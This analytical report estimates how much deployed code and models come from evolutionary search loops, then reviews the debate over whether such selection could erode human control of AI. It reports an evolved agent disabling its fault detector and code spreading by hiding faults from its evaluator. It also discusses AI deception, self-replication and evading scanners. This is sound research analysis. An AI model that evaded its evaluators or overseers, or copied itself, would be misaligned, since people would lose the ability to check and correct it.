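Any percentage depends on whether we count programs, lines of code, machines affected or capacity freed. Suppose a company runs 1,000 programs, averaging 10,000 lines each, on 10,000 machines. A search loop produced ten lines of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to all the machines. Those ten lines free as much capacity as 70 extra machines would provide.

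| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs containing evolved code | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Lines of code | 10 of 10 million | 0.0001% |
| Machines affected | 10,000 of 10,000 | 100% |
| Computing capacity saved | 70 of 10,000 machines | 0.7% |

All four results are correct, and they differ by a factor of up to a million. The 0.1% comes from counting the whole scheduler as evolved, although people wrote nearly all of it. The 0.7%, like Google's figure for its data centres, measures benefit rather than frequency.

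The share also depends on the period measured. If the company replaced 50 programs this year and search loops produced five of the new ones, the evolved share is 10% of this year's programs but 0.5% of all programs in use. A shift from design to selection would appear in new software years before it appeared in all software in use.

Reported speed-ups are another poor substitute for a share. The time a faster function saves depends on how much of the total running time it took up:

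time saved = function's share of running time × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

Making a function 90 times as fast saves just under 1% of the total running time if the function accounts for 1% of it, while making a function only 1.1 times as fast saves about 4.5% if it accounts for half.

The best way to judge whether selection is displacing design is to count individual artifacts of a given type, such as kernels or models, and see how often a search loop rather than a person determined the final form. The number of machines or users affected should accompany this count, but not replace it, because it measures how much depends on those artifacts.

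### Kernels at Meta

The largest documented use outside Google is at Meta, whose system KernelEvolve writes kernels for AI chips. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta needs so many kernels because its advertising system often has more than 1,500 different models, which run on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta itself. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another or fail to run at all, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a version for each.

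With KernelEvolve, an engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. A language model then writes candidates, and the evaluator scores each one:

fitness = running time of the standard version / running time of the candidate

The standard version is code that PyTorch, a common toolkit for building AI models, compiles automatically. If it takes 10 milliseconds and a candidate takes 4, the candidate scores 2.5. A candidate that gives wrong results or does not run scores zero. The system stores every candidate with its score and its parent, and uses one of several methods, including an evolutionary algorithm, to decide which candidates to develop further. It can create a new candidate by refining the parent, borrowing from siblings or starting afresh. This is a search loop in the strict sense because most candidates inherit from parents that the system has already scored.

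*KernelEvolve* describes a system that Meta runs continuously in production to make kernels for hundreds of models. According to Meta (2026), it raised the throughput of an advertising model called Andromeda by over 60% on NVIDIA chips, compared with a version that already used highly optimised kernels. It also raised the training throughput of another advertising model by over 25% on Meta's own chips. Meta reported these figures about its own system, as Google did for AlphaEvolve.

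Automatic tests compare each kernel's output with a reference version, and Meta describes the winning kernel as ready for production. People choose the goal and the starting specification, but Meta does not say whether an engineer reviews the code before release.

People would not have designed some of these kernels. If a chip has no kernel for one step in preparing a model's data, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to each request. Meta points out that automated search makes it practical to write kernels that would never have justified weeks of an expert's time. The evolved share of kernels could therefore rise even if people design as many as before.

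*KernelEvolve* reports that Meta has over 8,000 kernels in Triton, the main language KernelEvolve uses. Meta's account of the production system does not give the number that came from searches, so the evolved share of kernels can't be calculated. A rough minimum is possible for models. If the "hundreds" of models with evolved kernels means at least 200, and all of them are among the 1,500 advertising models, then evolved kernels run in at least 13% of those advertising models.

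Meta also trains smaller language models on records of the loop's successful searches, so that they need fewer attempts to write a good kernel. These models learn from evolved artifacts, but they do not count as evolved because ordinary training sets their weights. A kernel that such a model writes correctly on the first attempt would not count as evolved either. As the models improve, the share of kernels that come from search loops could therefore fall even if people write fewer kernels.

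### Faster production code that stayed in the sandbox

A company can test a search loop on production code without deploying the results, as Salesforce's work in *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The system, which is separate from the CODEEVOLVE of Assumpção and colleagues, begins with a profiler, which records how long each function runs and how often other code calls it. It then uses these records to find the functions most worth improving. This automates part of another decision, one that AlphaEvolve's users make themselves, although people set the thresholds.

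The team ran the search on seven functions from Salesforce's main Java codebase. Candidates had to compile and pass the existing tests, and the team timed them by replaying real customer traffic in an isolated copy of the system. The average speed-up was 15.2 times, compared with 7.1 times for a simpler tool that uses a language model to generate one improved version.

| Function's job | Single attempt | Search loop |
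|---|---|---|
| Filter a collection | 42.31 | 90.34 |
| Generate variants of an identifier | 1.58 | 8.44 |
| Compute a hash for a domain suffix | 1.32 | 2.06 |
| Build a name object | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Compare two names | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Compute a hash for a field | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| Serialise a record | 1.26 | 1.21 |

One function accounts for most of the average speed-up, and the median across the seven functions was only 1.85. In that one function, the original code scanned a whole list for every item in another list, and the search replaced these scans with a lookup table. For two lists of 1,000 items, that reduces up to a million comparisons to about 2,000 steps. The two methods used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search. In the last two rows, where a well-known substitution was enough, the single attempt did slightly better.

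Borra and colleagues do not report deploying any of the seven functions, and they leave human review of the results to future work. The experiment therefore does not add to the deployed share, even though the original code serves customers every day.

InfoQ lists a 15 to 20% cut in the delay before code suggestions appear in JetBrains' programming tools, and mentions that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to speed up scientific code. It also doesn't say how many evolved programs are in regular use in either case. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* describes using AI agents to improve a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to cut a network in two. The original algorithm is in the open-source package VieCut, but an improved version in a paper becomes deployed software only when users install it.

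### Optimisers and architectures

Search loops were contributing to deployed AI before language models began writing the variants they test. In 2023 Google researchers published Lion, an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. They started with AdamW, a standard human-designed optimiser, and evolved short programs by testing how well each one trained small models. The winning program was cluttered, so the researchers simplified it by hand before testing it on larger models. Lion uses only the direction in which each weight should move, and it moves every weight by the same amount. Google reported using it to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

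The Lion optimiser is a borderline case because its central idea came from the search, but people edited the winning program. A model trained with Lion gets its weights from gradient training, so only the optimiser is an evolved artifact. Counting every model trained with an evolved tool would inflate the total. Gemini, for example, would qualify because AlphaEvolve helped speed up its training.

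The same distinction applies to architectures. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, used automated search to choose the layout of its LFM2 models, released in 2025. The search measured candidates' speed and memory use on the kind of hardware that would run them. The chosen layout has many short convolutions, which combine neighbouring words with little computation, and a few attention layers, which can relate words far apart. The company's staff set the hardware limits and released the models. Liquid AI had earlier published an evolutionary method for such searches, called STAR, but the LFM2 search may or may not have kept a population of candidates. It chose only the layout, and ordinary training set the weights.

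Language models like LFM2 are still exceptions. Most widely used ones are variants of the transformer, an architecture that people designed in 2017. Their developers may still use automated searches for smaller choices, such as the number and width of layers, without announcing it.

### Prompts, scaffolds and training programs

Prompts and scaffolds are the hardest artifacts to count because they are easy to change and companies seldom publish them. GEPA, one of the systems in Pelleriti and colleagues' study, was designed to evolve prompts. It runs a prompt on a few examples, has a language model rewrite it based on what went wrong, and keeps several versions that do well on different examples. GEPA is available in DSPy, an open-source toolkit for building applications with language models. Any company can use it without disclosing that it did, and users of the finished product don't see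 the prompt or the search that produced it.

Published scaffolds are mostly research results. For example, *ShinkaEvolve* evolved a scaffold for competition mathematics over 75 generations. The scaffold has the model answer as several different experts, criticise the answers and combine them. This result is evidence that the method can work, but not that anyone relies on the scaffold.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has described something closer to regular use. In 2026 it reported that its model M2.7 had spent more than 100 rounds analysing failures, changing the code of an internal scaffold, running tests, and keeping or reversing each change. MiniMax's staff supplied the tests and released the model. The loop selected changes to the scaffold, while M2.7's weights came from training. Descriptions of M2.7 as a model that evolved itself obscure this difference.

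Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a small open-source project from 2026, applies a similar loop to a training program. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the trained model makes better predictions on text it has not seen. The loop keeps only one current version, so it counts as evolutionary search in the broad sense. Karpathy wrote the instructions and chose the measure. He added successful changes to nanochat, his public program for training small chatbots, which people use mainly for learning and experiments.

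Meta uses agents for this kind of work on a much larger scale. Its Ranking Engineer Agent proposes changes to advertising models, launches training runs that last hours or days, and uses the results to plan further runs (Meta, 2026). It tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and then uses the rest of its computing budget on the best candidates. An engineer approves the plan and budget beforehand, and people give final approval. In the first production trial, three engineers prepared proposals for improving eight models, work that had previously required two engineers per model.

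The proposals came from a process that selects earlier variants and builds on them, so they probably count as search in the broad sense. Meta does not say how many reached users. It reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" on six models but does not define the accuracy measure, so the gain is hard to interpret.

### Merged models on Hugging Face

Public model hubs offer the only figures that come close to a count. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts around two million models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied its complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. The hub often lacks details such as whether a model was merged, so trained annotators examined the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week. These models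 account for about half of all downloads.

| Period | Merged models' share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 1.4% |
| 2025, to August | 1.3% |

Even if search loops had chosen the recipe for all these merges, evolved merges would have been only about 1.3% of the sampled downloads in 2025. The peak came before Sakana AI published its evolutionary method in March 2024, so that method cannot explain it. Merging declined just as evolutionary merging became easy to use.

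The 1.3% is only a rough ceiling. It misses merges that developers did not disclose, and the less popular half of the market might contain more merges. It also leaves out commercial models available only through a company's own service. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a single download may serve a large company or never be run.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers more models, 1.86 million, in less detail. It reports that merges are "considerably more rare" than other ways of deriving one model from another, but does not give a number. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. In its sample, the descendants of merged language models also averaged 30% more downloads than those of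 comparable unmerged models. A small number of merges can therefore influence many later models, although a model fine-tuned from an evolved merge is not itself evolved.

The records behind these studies are incomplete. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models on the hub have a recorded parent and that over 60% have no documentation. Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the hub's standard description page, for 67% of models. These figures may conflict because the studies treated empty or automatically generated pages differently. Even when a model has a card, the card may not be useful, and about 30% of the cards of derived models contain wording that suggests a program wrote them.

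A model on the hub can have a long lineage without being the product of a search loop. Developers generally choose which model to build on, for their own reasons, and no single automated process scores the models and picks the parents. The resulting family trees can still look like a search loop's output. Laufer and colleagues found lineages nearly 40 generations deep and traits, such as licences and supported languages, that drift in consistent directions.

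### Why a merge tag does not reveal a search

Hugging Face records how one model derives from another, but not how the developer chose the settings. *Benchmarking Recommendation, Classification, and Tracing Based on Hugging Face Knowledge Graph* (2025) uses four relations between models: adapter, fine-tune, merge and quantise. An adapter is a small add-on to an existing model, and quantising stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A merge gets the same label whether the developer ran 1,000 scored trials to choose its settings or used the defaults.

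A published merge recipe rarely shows whether a person or a search chose its settings. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) gives complete recipes for merging a reasoning model with the team's own fine-tuned model. One recipe gives the reasoning model a mixing weight of 0.2 and keeps 30% of its changes, while the other model gets a weight of 0.6 and keeps all of its changes. A second recipe swaps the two sets of numbers. These round, symmetrical values suggest that people chose them, but a person can also round an optimiser's result from 0.5983 to 0.6. Nor does an odd-looking number prove that a search was used, since a person can arrive at one by hand.

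An evolutionary search ends with an ordinary merge that uses the numbers the search chose. It needs no more source models than any other merge, as *Model Merging* notes of MERGE³. The winning model's weights need not show how many other mixtures the search rejected.

*Arcee's MergeKit*, published in March 2024, reported that people had already used the toolkit to merge thousands of models. Arcee AI added an option for evolutionary search the following month, so those merges did not use it. A few of the developers may have written their own search programs, but there were probably very few evolved models at the time, and counting every model tagged as a merge would have put the number in the thousands.

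### The share of code that AI writes

Companies sometimes announce what share of their new code AI writes. The evolved share is narrower because it counts only code whose final version a search loop selected. Suppose a company adds 100,000 lines of code in a year. An AI model writes 60,000 of them, mostly in one pass or with ordinary corrections, and a search loop selects 50. AI wrote 60% of the new code, and the evolved share of the new code is 0.05%.

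The AI-written share and the evolved share can also change independently. Better models might write good code at the first attempt, which would raise the AI-written share and reduce the need for searches. An evolved merge recipe is a few numbers found by an optimiser that uses no language model, so it would raise the evolved share without adding AI-written code.

A coding agent that keeps only the edits that make a program faster is running a search loop in the broad sense, but a company's records may not separate that code from the rest of its AI-written code. If agents now spend much of their time improving code against a measurement, the share that comes from search loops under the broad definition could be several times the share under the strict one.

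### An estimate by type of artifact

The table below gives judgements, not measurements, of how common evolved artifacts are, based on the documented cases. It uses the strict definition except where noted.

| Type of artifact | Main evidence | Probable share by count |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of major commercial language models | Laboratories describe hand-made merges; no documented product has evolved weights | Close to zero |
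| Popular models on public hubs | All known merges had 1.3% of sampled downloads in 2025 | Well under 1% |
| Architectures and optimisers, broad sense | LFM2 and Lion | A few per cent at most |
| Kernels and similar code at Google and Meta | Regular production use, no published totals | Perhaps 1 to 10% |
| Other deployed software | A few named companies, mostly with one program each | Far below 1% |
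| Prompts and scaffolds | Available tools and internal use, few public records | Unknown, possibly several per cent |

The overall figure is low because there is so much ordinary software. Suppose the world has 100 million deployed programs, and 1,000 organisations have each deployed 100 evolved programs. Those evolved programs would be far more than are publicly documented, but still only 0.1% of the total. Reaching 1% would take a million. Extensive secret use could make the estimate for kernels badly wrong without changing the overall conclusion.

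Unlike most business software, low-level code is easy to score and runs constantly. InfoQ points out that all of AlphaEvolve's customers had a number to optimise, such as distance or forecast error. How far evolved code spreads will depend partly on how much other work people can score this way.

The estimated share depends more on how widely evolved components are used than on how many are kept secret. Google's scheduling rule affects its whole fleet, and Meta's evolved kernels run in models that serve billions of people. Much of the world's online advertising and computing probably passes through at least one evolved component, but that doesn't mean search loops designed the systems around those components.

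Google first deployed evolved low-level code in early 2024 or before. By July 2026, Meta was using such code continuously, and any Google Cloud customer could use a service for evolving it. The evolved share of deployed kernels is almost certainly growing, but merged models' share of downloads fell over part of the same period. There are no comparable figures for prompts, scaffolds or architectures, so nobody can yet show that the evolved share of all deployed AI is growing.

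### How to get a real count

Much of the necessary information already exists inside companies. *KernelEvolve* describes a database with every candidate's score, parent and location, which Meta could use to count how many of its 8,000 Triton kernels came from a search. What the public lacks is a link from such records to the code that went into use. A short provenance record attached to each released artifact could supply it:

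| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Artifact and version | Route planner 4.2, function that ranks aisles |
| Search system | OpenEvolve, with the language model named |
| Search effort | 3,000 candidates, 11 steps from start to winner |
| Evaluator | Version 7, written by an AI model and edited by two engineers |
| Later changes by people | Renamed variables, removed one unused branch |
| Approval | Head of logistics software, 4 March |
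| Comparison | Best of 3,000 independent samples was 2% slower |

The last entry would also help separate programs that needed cumulative selection from those the language model could have written without it. For merged models, Hugging Face could add a field to the merge tag, with choices such as "default settings", "chosen by hand" and "chosen by search". Developers might leave it blank, as most do with the name of the parent model, but merging software could fill it in automatically.

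Release notes could carry a shorter version that names the search system and the person who approved the result, which would let outsiders count evolved components without seeing the code. Peran and colleagues want researchers to label results from closed systems, report how results vary across runs, and treat evaluators as something others should be able to reproduce. Companies could not always publish their evaluators, which may contain customer data or trade secrets, but they could at least state who wrote them.

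Voluntary disclosure would still give a biased count, since companies have more reason to announce a success than a routine change. An auditor could avoid this bias by choosing deployed models and software at random and tracing how each one reached its final form. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) shows that such tracing is possible for open models, and how much work it takes. The study used public documents to reconstruct the models and datasets behind seven releases. One of them, Olmo 3 Instruct, had 409 ancestors up to eight steps back.

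The whole reconstruction contained 9,112 links between artifacts. Evidence for 7.3% of them came only from Hugging Face cards, while evidence for at least 59% came only from other sources, such as technical reports and training code. A census based only on the cards would therefore have missed more than half of the links, even for developers who publish unusually full records. For closed models, an auditor would need access to internal files.

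The sample has to be large because evolved artifacts are rare. If an auditor examines n artifacts at random and finds no evolved ones, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the share is under 0.1% would require tracing about 3,000 artifacts. Sampling each type separately is more efficient. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen kernels at one company were evolved, the share there would be about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 8%.

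To measure reach, an auditor could draw a second sample of functions in proportion to their running time, using the kind of data Salesforce's profiler already records. A kernel that runs all day would then be far more likely to enter the sample than a program that runs once a month. Repeating both samples each year, with the same definition of a search loop, would show whether the evolved share is growing overall and in the code that runs most.

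## Whether search under human goals is a sign of selection overtaking design

People and machines divide the five decisions in a search loop differently from case to case. In this table, "shared" means that a machine applies a rule people wrote, or an AI model drafts something for a person to approve.

| Case | Goal | Evaluator | Making of variants | Choice of parents | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
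| Sakana AI's merged models | People | People | Machine | Shared | People |
| AlphaEvolve, Google's scheduling rule | People | People | Machine | Shared | People |
| AlphaEvolve with a drafting assistant | People | Shared | Machine | Shared | People |
| KernelEvolve at Meta | People | People | Machine | Shared | Not stated |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People | People | Machine | Shared | None reported |
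| Hyperagents | People | People | Machine | Shared | None reported |
| EvoX, AgentDiscover and Organon | People | People | Machine | Machine | None reported |
| DuoArchitect | People | Shared | Machine | Shared | None reported |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, paper writing | People | Shared | Machine | Shared | None reported |

In every case, people set the goal and machines make the variants. The cases differ in how variants are evaluated and how parents are chosen, and some newer systems leave more of this to the machine. So far, the systems that let a model direct the choice of parents, or that replace their own evaluator, are all research projects. Whether this division of labour is an early stage of losing control depends on when selection becomes dangerous, and researchers disagree about that.

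### Why evolving AI might be a danger of its own

A common argument for AI risk is that a capable AI might seek to keep running and to gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from competition instead. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. It will often do better for its owner, and other companies will then want agents like it.

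Hendrycks argues that selection applies to AI because AI meets three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which amount to variation, heredity and selection. Many different AI systems exist, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread further than others. A new model that reuses an old one's architecture or training data will resemble it, which is enough for heredity even if the new model is not a copy.

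One objection is that people choose which systems to build and sell, so this is breeding rather than natural selection. Hendrycks replies that competition leaves them little choice. On this view, a company that adopts the most effective agent to avoid losing to its rivals is acting under competitive pressure, and nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. But this makes the concept too broad for judging search loops. A hand-written program is also under selection if customers prefer it to a rival's, so the share of software that comes from search loops would not show how strong selection is.

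Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a narrower boundary in their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on evolvable AI, which the abstract in The Living Library defines as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News' summary, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they acknowledge that AI has not yet crossed two thresholds, as people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. They also consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe than an uncontrolled ecosystem.

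They worry that breeding could turn into an ecosystem. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that developers will select AI for cognitive ability, which may also help it deceive people and avoid their control. A system doesn't have to be cleverer than people to harm them. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals' behaviour without any intelligence.

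Control that is almost complete may also fail, because it selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1,000 self-copying programs are loose on a network and one of them can hide from the scanner that deletes them. Each round, the scanner deletes 90% of the visible programs and the survivors double, so the visible programs shrink to a fifth of their number while the hidden ones double. About half of the remaining programs are hidden after three rounds, and about 91% after four. For this reason the three authors want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be complete.

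### Domestication and degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the main reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each evolving population has a position along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly small changes in traits alter fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Populations that score high on all dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. Computer viruses that spread without mutating, for example, are marginal because they supply no variation.

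Boudry and Friederich also argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. In paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are mostly small, and nobody directs either the changes or the selection. Engineers, by contrast, borrow from competitors, redesign products from scratch, and predict what a change will do.

The search loops in the table are marginal cases by these standards. AlphaEvolve's language model receives several earlier programs at once, so a child can inherit ideas from programs that are not its parent. In some systems, the model rewrites the whole program. The model's changes are directed, and the evaluator rewards what people asked for. M2N2's random merges are less directed than AlphaEvolve's edits, but people still set what its models compete for.

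Boudry and Friederich consider the direction of selection the most important dimension for predicting what selection will produce. They borrow a test from biology, where a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated population that escapes and breeds by itself has gone feral. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he uses the minimal definition to establish that selection applies to AI and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

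Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. But that danger would come from what the breeders wanted, and preventing it would mean stopping them.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition need not favour dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines with bad records and regulators enforce standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, since it has far more uses and even its makers understand it poorly.

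Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this picture assumes central control. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that anyone can copy and modify an open model. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry answers that people who select for different traits are still breeders, as medieval farmers were when they bred crops without central control. He adds that varied demands make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one dangerous type.

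Automerger, which merged random pairs of highly ranked models, is a test of this answer because no person picked the parents. People had still written the leaderboard's tests and started the program, so Boudry's description fits better. But no single breeder could have corrected the result if those tests rewarded the wrong thing. Varied tastes also offer less protection if nearly all buyers want more capable systems, which is the shared demand that worries the three authors.

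### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they responded on 2 July that even controlled breeding can go wrong. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their observable traits, or "phenotype", and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

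If a system has a disastrous failure once in a million uses, a test with 10,000 trials has about a 1% chance of revealing it. At ten million uses a day, that failure would happen about ten times daily.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that developers will probably have to judge AI by its outward behaviour and that this carries some risk. But breeders always worked that way until genetic engineering, and they produced docile dogs without knowing anything about genes. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because breeding has also repeatedly made potato varieties poisonous by reactivating dormant genes, as Boudry and Friederich mention.

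How far people can look beneath outward behaviour depends on the artifact. Engineers can read a short evolved program such as Google's scheduling formula. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers caught the agent that had disabled its fault detector by reading its code, which is closer to the agent's genes than its behaviour is. Nobody can read the weights of a merged model in this way, or those of the language model inside an evolved agent. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong for short evolved programs, provided that someone reads them, but it is fair for evolved weights.

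The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry replies that deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver to have a stake in the outcome. A moth's eyespots exist because they helped earlier moths leave offspring, whereas a deployed chatbot's spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, not whole systems struggling to survive.

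That reply works for an ordinary chatbot but not for every search loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects whole agents by their scores, so code can spread because it hides a fault from the evaluator. This meets Boudry's condition for deception even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. People controlled the loop that produced such code, so domestication does not rule out this kind of deception.

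In discussing how soon an ecosystem could arise, Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it allows a transition to uncontrolled evolution. In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, they still held that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. One of the two studies dates from 2025, so the two positions may differ partly in what they count as "full". None of the systems in the table copies itself to new computers.

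The three authors also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology, and gives the example of countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots although Covid caused far more of them. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty, and does not affect whether the growth of search loops is a sign of selection overtaking design. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

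### What a rising share would show

A larger share of evolved artifacts is what anyone would expect if search loops simply got better and cheaper. An observation is useful as a warning only if it is much more likely when the danger is real than when it is not:

new estimate = (old estimate × A) / (old estimate × A + (1 − old estimate) × B)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that people are losing control, and the alternative is that they are only breeding models and software more productively. A rise in the share of development done by automated search might have a 95% probability if people are losing control and 90% if they are not. Seeing that rise would increase the estimate only to 10.5%. Suppose instead that loops at several companies have begun to replace their own final evaluators without approval, which has a 60% probability if people are losing control and 10% if they are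 not. Seeing this would increase the estimate from 10% to 40%. These probabilities are invented, but the large difference between the two results does not depend on their exact values.

The share also combines artifacts that differ greatly in how much they matter for control. A more efficient scheduling formula cannot help anything escape, because it only ranks machines. Boudry makes a similar point about chess computers, which have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. A coding agent that can run commands is more of a concern, because programming skill is also useful for getting around restrictions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument therefore applies much more to the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors than to the low-level code that makes up most of the known deployments. One evolved agent in regular use with wide access to a company's systems would be stronger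 evidence for their view than a thousand more evolved kernels.

A falling share could be equally misleading, since better language models may need fewer searches even as people do less of the designing. Boudry and Friederich expect selection to matter less as human or artificial intelligence increases. They think AI systems able to improve themselves would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Machines could then do more of the designing and people less, with selection playing only a small part. The systems in which a model chooses which programs to build on are an early step in this direction, because they replace a fixed selection rule with judgement.

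Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study this kind of self-directed search mathematically. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and the first succeeds with probability p. The fastest-growing lineage is one whose members choose it with the same probability, because a lineage that always chose one action would die out the first time it failed. A lineage that chooses it with probability f loses growth in each generation:

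loss = p × log(p / f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

The agent makes several variants of its behaviour, keeps the one its evaluator rates best, and continues learning from it. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent approaches it just as quickly as it would the right one, and making more variants only speeds this up.

For example, suppose p is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. With Lo and Zhao's standard settings and one variant per generation, the agent's distance from the target, measured as a loss, shrinks a hundredfold in about six generations. Once the agent reaches the target, it keeps losing about 0.5% of its growth per generation. A rival lineage that already has the right behaviour will eventually outgrow the agent's, but in the long run each hundredfold reduction in the whole population's loss takes about 450 generations.

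In this model, selection by real results corrects the mistake, but only because the right behaviour still exists somewhere and the wrong one is not fatal. The model is very simple, but it shows a risk in search's growing share that exists even if no one loses control. More search under poor evaluators would produce more artifacts with the same faults, and small faults could last a long time.

If search produces a growing share of models and software, it could also weaken human control directly, because careful review would take too much time. Hendrycks predicts that people will check AI's work closely at first, then stop to save time after months without a correction. Human review is already a bottleneck for the Google-led encryption team. If all of Meta's more than 8,000 Triton kernels came from searches and each took an hour to read, reviewing them all would take one engineer about four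 working years, and a new generation of chips could require another full review. The amount of review per released artifact would therefore be a better indicator of human control than the number of artifacts.

### Changes that would tell breeding from loss of control

Several changes would be likely if people were losing control, but are not needed for breeding to become more productive.

| What to watch | More productive breeding | Loss of control | Cases so far |
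|---|---|---|---|
| Final evaluator | People write it or approve changes | The loop replaces it by criteria of its own | One research system replaces reviewers, by rules people wrote |
| Type of artifact | Mostly passive code | Agents with wide access and powers | Deployed cases are mostly passive code |
| Release | A person can refuse each version | New versions go into use automatically | People decide at Google; Meta does not say |
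| Copying | An operator starts every copy | Variants start and maintain copies | No case |
| Exploits | Reviewers find and remove them | They survive because they evade review | Researchers found several, often after the run |
| Way back | The old version still works | Nobody can run the service without the new one | Little public information |

No single row is enough to answer the question. Automatically releasing faster kernels could be harmless if the tests are thorough and engineers can restore the old version. Automatically releasing agents that also influence their own evaluator would combine three of the warning signs. By Boudry and Friederich's test, copying and release matter most because they determine who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would give more weight to the type of artifact, because breeding for ability could make the other changes more likely later.

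The evidence so far is consistent with a more productive form of selective breeding. Machines now generate the variants and, in some research systems, do much of the choosing of parents, but a breeder can delegate both tasks and still decide what the animals are for. The evidence is weakest on release and on whether people can reverse course afterward, because the public knows little about how the largest companies work. Search loops probably account for well under 1% of deployed artifacts, which limits the present harm but does not show who controls the loops.

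### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether an AI system and the software around it contain a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties to check, which give these results for three of the cases:

| Property | Google's scheduling rule | Sakana AI's merges | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances on its own | No | No | Partly: agents write successors, and the loop runs them |
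| Changes persist in later versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a means of variation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is under selection | Yes, by a simulator | Yes, by mathematics problems | Yes, by coding tests |
| Has access to its surroundings | No | No | Commands, in isolation with restricted network access |

Regulators could carry out this assessment with existing records, but three of the five properties hold for every search loop by definition, so they can't distinguish a dangerous loop from a harmless one. The other two, replication and access, help make that distinction, but Rana and Singh give no scale or cut-off for either. One possible measure is how many new instances a system can start, and how long it can keep them running, without human approval.

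Developers can check for some of these properties in their own systems. *EvoSci* (2026), which describes AI agents that evolve research ideas, examines the system's records for heritable variation, selection by fitness and lasting diversity. It finds that broad themes such as memory gave way to more specialised ones over the rounds. But this evidence is qualitative, and it concerns the properties that nearly all search loops share.

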